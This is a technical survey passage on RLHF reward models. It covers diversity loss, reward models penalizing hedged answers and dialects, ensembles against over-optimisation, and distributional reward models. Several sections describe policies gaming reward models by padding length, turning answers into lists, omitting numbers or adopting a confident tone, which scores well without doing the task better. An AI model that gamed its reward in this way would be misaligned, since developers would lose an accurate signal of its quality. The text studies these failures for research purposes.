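In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two families of open models with seven billion parameters through each stage of training. At every stage, the model wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. They then used a base model from the other family to measure how surprising each token was, given the text before it. The table shows how average surprise changed relative to stories from the same family's base model.

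| Stage of training | OLMo-2 | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −9.2% | −24.9% |
| DPO | −7.0% | −24.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | −7.7% | not used |

The drop occurs during supervised fine-tuning, before the models have learned from any comparisons, and DPO reverses a little of it. In a different measurement, each family's fully trained model assigned higher probability to the DPO stories than to the supervised ones, relative to the family's base model, on all ten prompts. Preference training seems to have moved the writing further toward a family style without making it more predictable to a model outside the family. Neither measurement captures variety directly, since ten very different stories can all be easy to predict.

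Nik Khah and Bahreini also tested whether training makes a model favor predictable writing when it acts as a judge. They asked the model at each training stage which of two stories was better and found almost no change. The preference for the more predictable story grew by at most about 2.7 percentage points for an average pair (95% bound). This makes it less likely that language-model judges of this size push policies toward predictable prose, but dedicated reward models, which learn from human comparisons, might still do so.

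Other evidence is mixed. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, supervised fine-tuning can make outputs either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and data, so it isn't a general cause of collapse. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) cites Kirk and colleagues (2024), among others, for the claim that alignment concentrates probability on a narrow set of answers and makes answers less varied in meaning.

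The training stages are also hard to separate in practice. Branwen notes that developers often use ChatGPT to write or rewrite their training data, so models without any RLHF can imitate ChatGPT's habits. Supervised fine-tuning on such data could pass on a narrowing of outputs that began with another company's reward model.

### Nothing in the objective rewards variety

Training against even a perfect reward model can produce a policy that tells the same joke every time. The reward model scores each answer using only that answer and its prompt, so a joke's score doesn't fall when the policy repeats it to other users.

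Suppose the reference model produces 25 jokes equally often, and one is slightly better and scores 0.3 higher than the rest. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, training raises that joke's share of the outputs from 4% to 46%. With β = 0.05, its share rises to 94%, and without a KL penalty it rises to 100%. The reward model here makes no errors and has no uncertainty.

Some of this narrowing is desirable. If a model assigns a statement an 80% probability of being true, a user wants to hear "probably" every time, not "yes" in four conversations out of five and "no" in the fifth. Narrowing is less desirable for jokes, names and story ideas, because their value to a user or a community partly depends on what else the model has produced.

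If answers are repetitive across conversations because the objective scores each conversation separately, asking for several answers at once should help. The repetition then appears within a single text, and a list of five identical jokes is plainly bad. *Verbalized Sampling* recommends prompting for five answers along with their probabilities. In creative writing, this increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over asking for one answer at a time.

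The stated probabilities may not matter much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for answers with probabilities did about as well as simply asking for all possible answers, or worse. On a set of simple questions, GPT-4o's coverage after 100 answers was 93% with the plain request and 87% with a similar prompt that also asked for probabilities. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model covered 92% with the plain request and 94% with probabilities. Most of the benefit could therefore come from producing the answers together.

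Some training methods reward variety directly. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* describes one that keeps rare but good answers in the preference data and another that adds rewards for novelty and surprise. If such methods succeed, they would show that variety can be recovered, but not why the policy lost it. A novelty bonus could equally offset a reward model's low scores for answers it is uncertain about or annotators' preference for familiar answers.

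### Scores for equally good answers

The joke example assumes that one answer is slightly better. Reward models may also give different scores to answers that people like equally, and the policy would then repeat one of them for no good reason. Jiang and colleagues tested this with unusually dense human ratings. For each of 50 requests, they collected 25 ratings of each of 15 answers, on a scale from 1 to 5, and 25 judgements of each of 10 pairs, for a total of 31,250.

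The researchers compared average human ratings with scores from six highly ranked reward models, four language-model judges and 56 language models. For the 56 language models, the score was the likelihood the model assigned to the text. The researchers then repeated the comparison on answers of similar quality and on answers the annotators disagreed on. In both subsets, the correlation with human ratings fell substantially for all three kinds of scorer.

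Jiang and colleagues conclude that current reward models are poorly calibrated where several answers are equally good or where tastes differ. The claim about equally good answers is hard to establish with correlations, because they fall when the answers in a sample become more similar in quality. Suppose that human ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and that a reward model's score equals the rating plus a random error with the same standard deviation. The correlation between scores and ratings is then 0.71. If the researchers keep only answers whose ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation drops to 0.45, although the reward model's errors are no larger.

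A similar problem affects the divisive answers. An average near 1 or 5 requires most people to agree, so answers with widely spread ratings tend to have averages in the middle of the scale. Their averages are also less precise. With 25 ratings, a standard deviation of 1.5 gives a standard error of 0.3, compared with 0.1 for a standard deviation of 0.5. The smallest subset of divisive answers contained only 15 of the 750 answers (2%).

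The experiment shows that reward models are least useful for choosing among good answers, whatever the reason. Random errors in scoring these answers make a policy repeat the ones that are overrated, which may be unusual rather than conventional. Repetition alone is therefore poor evidence that a policy is playing safe.

### Hedged answers lose

A policy that plays safe writes answers that reliably score well. These answers aren't necessarily worded cautiously, and direct tests of reward models suggest that cautious wording usually lowers the score.

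In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some of the answers to questions with known answers. When only the correct answer had this hedge, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged, although the hedged version is more honest.

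In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) attached confidence ratings to answers from RewardBench. The prompt asked for a rating from 0 to 10, and they added a random number from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low confidence. The table shows results for ArmoRM, a reward model, and for a Tulu 2 model trained with DPO, which can serve as one. The percentages leave out the few comparisons that had no winner.

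| Comparison | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer beats worse one, no confidence stated | 92% | 75% |
| Better answer with low confidence beats worse one with high | 41% | 64% |
| Better answer: high-confidence copy beats low-confidence copy | 97% | 60% |
| Worse answer: high-confidence copy beats low-confidence copy | 87% | 59% |

A random confidence score at the end of the text often affected ArmoRM's reward more than the difference in quality between two answers did. ArmoRM favoured high confidence somewhat less often on the worse answers, so quality had a small effect on this preference. Leng and colleagues also found that models trained with PPO or DPO stated high confidence on common-sense questions much more consistently than the same models had after supervised fine-tuning. Rewards that favour high confidence would encourage this behaviour.

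Model uncertainty doesn't explain the penalty for hedging. If a hedge only made an answer less familiar, shrinkage toward the average would raise a bad answer's score, but these reward models lowered it. It seems more likely that they learned to penalize hedging from their training data, where annotators may have chosen confident answers because they liked them or because those answers were more often correct.

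A repair by Fein and colleagues supports this interpretation. They averaged a reward model's internal states separately over hedged and direct answers, then removed the direction in which the two averages differed. This greatly reduced the penalty on hedged answers. Afterwards, each model scored the direct version of an answer higher on questions whose answers it had ranked correctly, and the hedged version higher on questions whose answers it had ranked wrongly. The reward models therefore contained some information about their reliability, which the general penalty on hedging had hidden.

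When a reward model's uncertainty affects its scores, the safest answer for a policy is a conventional claim in a confident tone. Cautious wording raises the score only where the labels favour it, as with the exaggerated therapy advice that policies in the early Anthropic project gave after training on harmlessness comparisons. Researchers who count hedges or refusals would therefore miss much of the safe behaviour that a learned score encourages, and would mistake some preferences learned from the labels for caution.

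What counts as safe also depends on the reward model. Fein and colleagues gave reward models correct answers to school mathematics problems in two versions, one about 170 words long and one padded to about 480. The oldest reward model rewarded the padding. Several newer ones, trained on data curated to remove a bias toward length, overcorrected and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. A policy would therefore play safe by writing more if it were trained on the oldest model and less if it were trained on these newer ones.

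### Unfamiliar styles and dialects

If reward models give lower scores to text unlike their training data, their scores should depend on style even when the content is the same. Fein and colleagues looked for this dependence in 4,800 answers to real users' prompts, taken from a data set of outputs from 24 language models. They measured how much probability each of ten other models assigned to an answer, relative to the other nine. This shows how much the answer resembles that model's style. They then correlated this measure with the scores from each of the five reward models.

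The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size and reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction for individual models. Resemblance to a particular model's style was therefore associated with about 1% of the variation in score ranks on average, and with up to 16% in the strongest cases. The reward models favoured some models' styles and penalised others. The test didn't measure how rare each style was in a reward model's training data, so it can't show whether reward models generally mark down unfamiliar writing. Good answers may also be more common in some styles than in others.

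Dialects offer a clearer comparison, because a translation can keep the meaning while changing the form. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used rules to convert 1,843 RewardBench prompts and their answers into African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and sound patterns. All 17 reward models they tested were less accurate on the converted texts than on the originals, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. When a user asked for a partner's phone PIN in mainstream English, one reward model correctly preferred a refusal, but after conversion it preferred the answer that disclosed the PIN.

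Scarce training data would cause lower accuracy. But the reward models also gave the converted answers lower scores overall, which shrinkage alone wouldn't explain. Annotators' prejudice against the dialect could explain the lower scores. The conversion itself could too, since dialect speakers who validated part of the method rated such texts only 3 out of 5 for naturalness.

The researchers' second test gives good reason to suspect that the conversion caused the apparent penalty for the dialect. It used 2,365 pairs of texts written or transcribed from people who speak the dialect, with human translations into mainstream English. Only 6 of the 17 reward models scored the mainstream version higher on average, and 9 significantly favoured the dialect. These texts were mostly social media posts, scored without a prompt, so they are weak evidence of how the models score answers to users' questions.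 There is good evidence that the models lose accuracy on converted text, but not that they penalise the dialect in general.

Neither study trained a policy on the scores. Fein and colleagues say they didn't examine how much models pick up these biases during RLHF.

### Isolating the scorer's uncertainty

To measure how much a reward model's uncertainty narrows a policy's outputs, an experiment would have to vary the reward model's training data while keeping the judgements fixed. It could use rhymed and free verse, scored by a known rule instead of annotators. The researchers could then make both kinds of poem equally good on average and give every pair the same amount of random disagreement.

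The researchers would then build two equally large sets of comparisons, one in which 95% of the poems rhyme and one in which 95% are free verse. They would train a reward model on each set and use it to train a copy of the same policy, with the same prompts, β and number of steps. Since one reward model might overrate a rare style by chance, they would need to repeat the training with many random samples of the data.

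The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Reward model saw mostly rhymed verse | Reward model saw mostly free verse |
|---|---|---|
| The scorer discounts weak evidence | Policy moves toward rhyme | Policy moves toward free verse |
| The policy exploits weak evidence | Policy moves toward free verse | Policy moves toward rhyme |
| The reference model's habits decide | Same direction in both | Same direction in both |
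| Variety has no reward | Fewer distinct poems in either style | Fewer distinct poems in either style |

This version would leave out annotators' taste, because the scoring rule treats the styles equally. The researchers could add it by giving rhyme a fixed bonus, then check whether the policy still moves toward rhyme when free verse dominates the data.

The error variances from the earlier example, 0.1 for the common style and 3 for the rare one, give a rough idea of the effect's size. With a reference policy that writes both styles equally often, the exact solution raises the common style's share from 50% to 58% at β = 1 and to 79% at β = 0.5 if the reward model shrinks its estimates correctly. If the reward model doesn't shrink them, the share falls to 19% at β = 1 and 0.3% at β = 0.5. To detect caution, the experiment would need enough poems to pick up a change of a few percentage points,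 while exploitation should be easy to see.

Leng and colleagues used a similar design to study stated confidence. They noted that ordinary preference data rarely include confidence ratings, so they fine-tuned a reward model on comparisons that did. It learned to prefer high ratings on good answers and low ratings on bad ones. On school mathematics problems, a Llama model with eight billion parameters trained on the new scores had a calibration error 6.4 percentage points lower and accuracy 2.7 points higher than one trained in the usual way.

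Their experiment shows that filling a gap in a reward model's data can change how a policy behaves. However, the added comparisons also taught the reward model which confidence ratings to prefer, so the improvement could come from that new preference instead of reduced uncertainty. Separating these explanations would require comparisons that make confidence ratings familiar to the reward model without favouring high or low ones.

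## Ensembles of reward models

A single score doesn't show how much data supports it. One remedy is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, on the same task and compare their scores for the same answer. The members of the ensemble should give similar scores when the preference data are enough to determine how good an answer is. When they aren't, each member extrapolates differently and the scores spread apart. In the earlier example, no training answer had more than four citations, so a reward model could give an answer with 30 citations a lead of 15 or a lead of 2. If an ensemble had members of both kinds, their disagreement would show that the data don't determine the size of the lead.

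### How members differ, and what that costs

Ensemble members that start from the same weights and see the same data in the same order end up identical, so something has to vary between them. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, changed only the random seed for fine-tuning, which sets the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training pairs. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, also varied the data by having each member ignore a random half of the comparisons and count the rest double. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models with different starting weights and different samples of the same web text, then turned each one into a reward model.

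Ensembles take less compute when their members share most of the network. Eisenstein and colleagues mention an ensemble by Zhai and colleagues in which the members are adapters, small sets of extra weights added to one common model. The ten members in *Towards Reliable Alignment* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) share even more, since each is a final layer on the same frozen network.

| What differs between k members | Training | Scoring one answer |
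|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | k pretraining runs and k fine-tuning runs | k passes through a network |
| Fine-tuning seed or data sample | k fine-tuning runs | k passes |
| Adapters | k smaller fine-tuning runs | about k passes, with one stored network |
| Final layer only | one fine-tuning run and a short extra one | about one pass |

The computation needed for scoring matters because reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the policy generates. Separate models also need more storage. Ten copies of Banerjee and Gopalan's two-billion-parameter model would take up about 90 gigabytes, compared with 9.34 for the shared version. A follow-up paper, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025), reports that the first reward model took 51 hours to train on four graphics processors, and that training all ten final layers took another seven hours.

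### What the spread measures

Suppose that each member's score is the answer's true quality plus an error that all the members share plus an error of its own. Let C be the variance of the shared error and E the variance of a member's own error. The average of k members then has an error variance of

C + E/k

while the variance among the members' scores is about E, however large C may be.

In the example with two kinds of answer, the error on unusual answers had a variance of 3. If the ensemble's members share half of that variance, averaging five members reduces it to 1.8 and averaging ten reduces it to 1.65. Adding more members cannot bring it below 1.5, the shared part. A developer who assumed that the errors were independent would see a variance of 1.5 among five members and conclude that their average had an error variance of 0.3, a sixth of the true figure.

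Averaging an ensemble's scores thus cancels some of the error, even if nobody looks at the spread. The spread can also help detect the part of the error that members don't share, but not C.

The spread among ensemble members also doesn't measure annotator disagreement. If readers are evenly split on the two goldfish poems, every member learns to predict that split given enough votes, so the spread is small.

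### Three rules for combining scores

Policy training needs one number per answer, so the developer has to combine the members' scores r₁ to r_k. Coste and colleagues compared three rules:

mean: m = (1/k) · Σ r_i

minimum: the lowest of the r_i

variance penalty: m − λ · (1/k) · Σ (r_i − m)²

The weight λ sets how much the score drops when members disagree. The table shows the rules applied to three made-up answers to the same prompt, with ten members and λ = 0.5. Eight members give answer A a high score and two give it a low one.

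| Answer | Scores from ten members | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | eight give 2, two give −1 | 1.4 | −1 | 0.68 |
| B | all give 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| C | eight give 0, two give 8 | 1.6 | 0 | −3.5 |

C has the highest mean because of two extreme scores. Coste and colleagues object to using the mean because a policy can still exploit one faulty member if that member's error is large enough. The minimum and the variance penalty both rank B first. The minimum ranks A last because it ignores A's eight high scores, while the variance penalty ranks C last because its scores are the most spread out.

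Whether B is better than A depends on why two members gave A a low score, which the ten scores alone don't show. If those two members made independent errors, the mean of 1.4 is a good estimate and A should rank above B. If A contains a false claim that only those two members detect, its quality is probably closer to −1.

The variance penalty also depends on the scale of the scores. With λ = 0.2, A scores 1.11, which is higher than B. If every member's scores double, the variance quadruples, and B scores 2.0 to A's 1.65. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation avoids this problem. Taking the minimum requires no tuning, but the estimate tends to fall as the ensemble grows. If the members' scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten is 1.54 below.

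A rule that compares raw scores across members works only if the members share a zero point. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't provide one, because it depends only on the difference between scores. If one member scores every answer to a prompt 5 points lower than the others do, an ensemble that takes the minimum score will nearly always use that member's. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, which pulls their average toward zero. The penalty resembles the one that Hong and colleagues use against extreme scores.

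### Whether spread tracks error

In 2022, Gleave and Irving tested whether ensemble members disagree most where their average is most wrong. Their main reward models had 417 million parameters and learned from human comparisons of summaries. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, but calibration doesn't distinguish annotator disagreement from model uncertainty. To separate the two, they trained one reward model on all the human data and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then drew artificial labels from those probabilities, trained ensembles on part of the data, and measured how far each ensemble's predictions were from the known probabilities.

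The rank correlation between spread and error was at most 0.36. If both were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.36 would mean that, of two randomly chosen pairs, the one with the larger spread had the larger error about 62% of the time. Larger ensembles and larger networks raised the correlation modestly. Varying the data as well as the seed made no significant difference.

The spread also didn't help choose which pairs to label. An ensemble trained on 4,096 comparisons chosen for the largest spread was no more accurate than one trained on a random selection. Paul Christiano and colleagues had used a similar method in 2017 on simulated robots and Atari games, where it reduced the need for labels in about three quarters of the tasks.

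Gleave and Irving suspect that the shared pretrained model explains the difference. In most earlier work on ensembles, researchers trained each member from scratch. A reward model for language can learn from relatively few comparisons because it stays close to a pretrained network that already represents text well, but staying close to the same network also makes the members alike. If they are right, this similarity makes disagreement between members a weaker measure of uncertainty.

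### Coste and colleagues: ensembles under heavy optimisation

A weak correlation on ordinary pairs could still be useful during optimisation, because optimisation selects the answers with the largest errors. Coste and colleagues tested this using Gao and colleagues' design, with a seven-billion-parameter gold model that labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. Most of the experiments used five reward models of 44 million parameters trained on those labels. In one version, they reversed a random 25% of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

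The first experiments used best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers per prompt. Without label noise, all three rules raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average for single members. With noise, the improvement was up to 70% according to the paper's abstract and about 75% according to its results section. These percentages depend on where zero lies on the gold scale, so the shape of the curves is more informative. Of the three rules, only the mean led to over-optimisation, and only when the labels were noisy.

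The ensembles were less effective at preventing over-optimisation in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, taking the minimum score or penalising variance reduced over-optimisation and gave the best final scores, but the gold score still declined somewhat. Adding a small KL penalty, with β = 0.01, stopped the decline without a noticeable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, with β = 0.2, which held the policy so close to its starting point that its final score was much lower.

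With noisy labels and the mean rule, the variance among the members' scores also grew about 2.5-fold during training, as the policy moved toward answers on which the members disagreed. With a variance penalty of λ = 0.1, it grew by only 20%. The evidence that the answers were better comes from the gold scores, because the penalty trains the policy to avoid variance whether or not its answers improve.

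Four or five members were enough. Adding a fourth member made a noticeable difference, but a fifth made little. The gains from ensembling added to those from larger reward models and more data. A wide range of values for λ worked well.

These results fit the distinction between averaging the models' scores and using their spread. In best-of-n without label noise, the mean did about as well as the cautious rules, so averaging can explain most of the gain. Using the spread made a clear difference when labels were noisy or when reinforcement learning pushed the policy further.

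### Eisenstein and colleagues: the effect of shared pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons instead of a gold model's labels, and their results were less encouraging. They fine-tuned each of five pretrained models with five different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that stick to the facts of a news article.

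The 25 reward models performed almost equally well on ordinary test data. The three-billion-parameter models for Reddit summaries averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They disagreed much more when picking the best of many answers. When two of these models picked the best of 64 summaries, they chose the same one 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 26% if they didn't.

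The researchers also had the other reward models score the summary that each model scored highest. On average, a three-billion-parameter model gave its top summary out of 64 a score of 2.88. Models from the same pretraining run gave that summary 2.63, and models from other runs gave it 2.35. Scores from the same run therefore revealed a little under half of the overestimate that scores from other runs revealed. For smaller reward models, the share was between a quarter and a third. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that Bai and colleagues may have understated over-optimisation when they checked for it with two reward models, because both models were pretrained on the same data.

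Ensembles also worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs. In the best-of-64 test on Reddit summaries, a larger reward model compared each selected summary with an ordinary one from the starting policy. Summaries picked by single three-billion-parameter models won 85.3% of the time. Averaging the scores of five models with different fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and averaging the scores of five models from different pretraining runs raised it to 90.0%.

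The rule for combining the members' scores mattered less than the choice of members. With five pretraining runs, the win rate was 90.0% for the mean, 89.5% for the mean minus one standard deviation, 88.9% for the median and 88.3% for the minimum. With the smallest reward models, the cautious rules beat the mean by about a percentage point or less. This is more evidence that much of an ensemble's benefit comes from averaging.

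For reinforcement learning, the table gives the larger model's average score for the trained policy's Reddit summaries. All the ensembles use the mean, and a lower β lets the policy move further from its reference model.

| Size of each reward model | β | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| 220 million | 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
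| 770 million | 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| 770 million | 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 0.03 | 1.59 | 2.09 | 2.00 |
| 3 billion | 0.01 | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

With the smallest reward models, loosening the penalty made every policy worse, but the decline was smaller with an ensemble from five pretraining runs. At 770 million parameters, only the policy trained with the ensemble from different pretraining runs kept improving as the penalty loosened. At three billion, both ensembles did much better than a single model and about as well as each other.

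This judge was trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models it was checking, so it probably shared some of their errors. The researchers therefore also used PaLM 2, a Google language model that hadn't seen those comparisons. PaLM 2's judgments also showed ensembles beating single models, but they showed more cases in which further reinforcement learning lowered the win rate. Ensemble members have the same problem as the first judge, because errors they share from common training don't show up as disagreement between them.

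### Errors that no ensemble caught

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for habits that the trained policies had exaggerated, and found five that survived even with members from different pretraining runs:

- Assistant answers turned into lists. About 8% of the answers in the preference data had this format, whether annotators had preferred or rejected them. After training with the ensemble, about half did.
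- Reddit summaries doubled in length, although annotators had favoured longer ones only slightly.
- Reddit summaries copied much longer stretches of the original post.
- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became very short.
- The same news summaries left out numbers, which are easy to get wrong.

All five are ways to score well without doing the task better. A summary with very few claims contains few false ones, and every member of the ensemble had learned to reward such summaries.

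The evidence is weaker for lists than for the other habits. When the researchers trained a separate policy on each of the five members, three of the policies reached the same rate of about 50%. The other two members apparently encouraged lists less, so a more cautious rule than the mean might have helped. News summaries showed the same shortening with every member, so no way of combining the scores would have fixed it.

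They explain the failures by noting that ensembles are more informative about some answers than others. Members tend to disagree about answers near the boundary between good and bad, because small differences in training move that boundary. Far from the training data, they can all extrapolate in the same direction. In the citation example, five networks that each continue the line beyond four citations will agree closely about an answer with 30, because they learned the same slope from the same data. The low spread then reflects the developers' choice of network more than evidence about citations.

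Coste and colleagues found that a cautious rule with a small KL penalty prevented over-optimisation, but Eisenstein and colleagues found that over-optimisation persisted in some form. The studies differed in their labels, models, judges and amount of training, so it isn't clear which difference mattered most. One plausible reason for the conflicting results is that random label noise gives ensemble members different errors, which an ensemble is good at removing, while human comparisons contain consistent preferences for features such as length, which every member learns.

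### How far identically configured models disagree

In 2024, Banerjee and Gopalan measured how much the ten members of their ensemble disagreed on four parts of RewardBench. The variance of the ten scores for each preferred answer ranged from 3 to 14, with an average above 4 in every part. A variance of 4 means a standard deviation of 2, which is equal to the score gap for an 88% preference. The score gaps also varied between members, so differences in the members' zero points can't explain all of the spread.

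The researchers describe the ten as independently trained, but all ten use the same internal state from one frozen network. If that network fails to represent something about an answer, such as whether a citation is real, none of the ten can take it into account. Fully separate models could therefore disagree more. But the final layers were trained for only half a pass through the data at a low learning rate, so some of the spread in their scores may come from their random starting weights. The measurement shows that scores can vary a lot even when the training recipe is the same, but it is a poor guide to how uncertain a reward model should be about a particular answer.

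The same researchers then used the spread in reinforcement learning, scaling the KL penalty for each answer according to how much the members disagreed about it. The policy stays close to its reference model where they disagree and can move further where they agree. In 2024, this made GPT-2 policies more consistent but worse on average. A separate reward model gave them a mean score of 0.22, compared with 0.34 for ordinary training and 0.19 for the original model.

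The 2025 comparison was more favourable. Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 policies with each method on different prompts. The policies averaged 0.34 with the scaled penalty and 0.31 without it, which is not a significant difference. However, only 5% of the policies with the scaled penalty did worse than the original model, compared with 29% of those without it. This suggests that accounting for spread mainly makes bad training runs rarer. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, so the size of the effect may not carry over to today's models.

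### Averaging the weights

An ensemble normally has to run every member on every answer. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, avoid this by fine-tuning several reward models and averaging their weights into a single network. If a connection has a weight of 0.10 in one of two models and 0.14 in the other, its weight in the averaged network is 0.12.

Averaging the weights of two arbitrary networks usually produces a useless one, because different neurons can handle the same feature in each. *WARM* argues that averaging works for reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model because they remain linearly mode connected, meaning that any interpolation between their weights performs about as well as the originals. Fine-tuning changes the weights only a little, and small changes in weights have nearly proportional effects on the output, so the averaged network's score is close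 to the mean of the members' scores. It is exactly the mean when the members differ only in their final layer, as in Banerjee and Gopalan's design.

Ramé and colleagues report that averaging the weights of an ensemble's reward models is more efficient than combining their predictions, and makes the score more reliable when the policy's answers shift or the preference labels are inconsistent. On a summarisation task, a policy trained with the weight-averaged model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model.

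The method gains the benefit of averaging, but it produces a single score that doesn't show where the members disagree, so nobody can apply a minimum or a variance penalty. It also requires members with the same pretraining, which Eisenstein and colleagues found to be the most alike. A developer could keep the original models and run them on selected answers to check for disagreement, using as much computation on those answers as an ordinary ensemble would.

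### When agreement is evidence

Suppose each member of a five-model ensemble overrates 30% of bad answers. If the members' errors are independent, all five overrate only 0.24% of bad answers, so a high score from all five is strong evidence that an answer is good.

Suppose instead that a fifth of bad answers have a flaw that no member can detect, and that each member independently overrates 12.5% of the rest. A single member still overrates 30% of bad answers, so testing members one at a time wouldn't reveal the difference. But all five members now overrate the same 20% of bad answers, and ten members would too. Nearly every bad answer that gets past all five has the shared flaw. A policy trained against the ensemble moves toward those answers, because the cautious rules lower the scores of the others.

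Agreement between ensemble members is therefore most informative when their training differed in ways that could have made them disagree. Using different fine-tuning seeds can expose errors that come from chance in fine-tuning, and using different pretraining runs can also expose some errors in how a network represents text. Neither can expose a preference that annotators introduced into the labels, such as a preference for longer responses, because every member learns from those labels. Detecting this kind of error requires new human judgements or a judge with different training.

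Agreement among ensemble members is stronger evidence when the answer resembles those in the preference data. If the data contain many similar answers with varied outcomes, each member could learn to tell the good ones from the bad, and their agreement probably reflects that evidence. If the answer lies far outside the data, the members may agree only because similar networks extrapolate similarly. Developers can check whether the policy's answers have moved away from the data without using an ensemble, by comparing them with the answers annotators saw. For example, a simple count would show a rise in lists from 8% of answers to 50%.

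## Single models that report a spread as well as a score

A single network can output a measure of spread in the same pass that produces the score, whereas an ensemble needs several members to produce one. Researchers call such a network a distributional reward model. Distributional preference learning and the model from *Diverging Preferences* are early examples, and both use the spread to represent annotator disagreement. Other designs differ in their outputs and training data, which affects what a wide spread means.

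| Type of model | Output for each answer | Usual training data | What a wide spread mostly reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-and-variance head | Mean and standard deviation | Ratings or choices | Annotator disagreement and poor fit |
| Quantile head | Several quantiles | Ratings | Annotator disagreement and poor fit |
| Conformal interval | Quantiles adjusted on held-out data | Ratings | Annotator disagreement and poor fit |
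| Ordinal model | A probability for each possible rating | Choices, sometimes with quality labels | Annotator disagreement, if the data determine it |
| Bayesian layer or adapter | Mean and standard deviation | Choices | Model uncertainty |

### Learning a spread from ratings

In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) train a network called URM on human ratings. For each rated attribute, such as helpfulness or coherence, it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s. A weighted sum of the attributes gives the score, and the sum of their variances gives the uncertainty. Lou and colleagues intend this spread to capture annotator disagreement. They measure model uncertainty with an ensemble of three such networks.

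They tried two training losses. One is maximum likelihood, which for a rating R gives, up to a constant,

log s + (R − μ)² / (2s²)

A larger s reduces the penalty for errors, but the first term keeps s from growing without limit. The best s is the root-mean-square distance of the ratings from μ. If five annotators rate an answer 4, 4, 4, 0 and 0, the best fit is μ = 2.4 and s = 1.96. If they rate it 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3, μ is still 2.4 but s is 0.49.

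URM's training data, HelpSteer2, originally had just one summary rating per attribute for each answer. The network therefore has to learn the spread, s, from how much ratings vary among answers it represents similarly. Some of that variation comes from differences in quality that the network doesn't detect, so a wide spread can reflect a poor fit as well as disagreement among raters.

The other loss draws a random score from the predicted distribution and penalises its squared distance from R. On average this equals

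(μ − R)² + s²

which is lowest at s = 0, however much annotators disagree. The table shows RewardBench accuracy for URMs built on two existing reward models.

| Version | Built on Skywork-RM | Built on FsfairX-RM |
|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, unchanged | 92.5 | 84.4 |
| One number per attribute | 92.0 | 88.3 |
| Mean and spread, maximum likelihood | 91.7 | 87.6 |
| Mean and spread, random score | 92.9 | 89.9 |

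The random-score loss did best in both cases, but it doesn't train the network to produce an accurate spread. The noise may have helped by regularising the training. Maximum likelihood does train the network to produce a spread, but it ranked answers slightly worse than a head with one number per attribute. Lou and colleagues report that URM's uncertainty could still pick out unreliable scores. There is no reason to expect this from the random-score loss, which pushes every spread toward zero.

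A normal distribution is a poor description of ratings like 4, 4, 4, 0 and 0. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) avoids this assumption by having the network predict quantiles, the values below which given shares of the ratings fall. To learn the quantile at level τ, a network minimises the pinball loss

τ · max(0, u) + (1 − τ) · max(0, −u)

where u is the rating minus the prediction. At τ = 0.9, a prediction that is one point too low costs 0.9 and one that is a point too high costs 0.1. The two kinds of error balance when about 90% of ratings fall below the prediction. For the divided annotators above, the 10% and 90% quantiles are 0 and 4, and for the others they are 2 and 3. The paper proposes using such distributions for risk-aware RLHF, in which an answer's worst plausible ratings can count for more than its average.

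### Conformal intervals

A network's quantiles can be wrong. UARM, introduced in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), corrects them with conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to adjust the width of intervals. For example, the network's quantiles might divide the scale into 20 bins that should each contain 5% of the ratings. If the developer wants intervals that contain the true rating 90% of the time, conformal prediction adjusts their width to meet that target.

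For each of 999 held-out answers, the developer finds the smallest number k for which the narrowest block of k neighbouring bins contains the actual rating. The developer then sorts the 999 values of k and takes the 900th smallest. If that value is 19, the interval for a new answer is its narrowest block of 19 neighbouring bins. With perfect quantiles, about 18 bins would have been enough, so the correction has widened the intervals a little.

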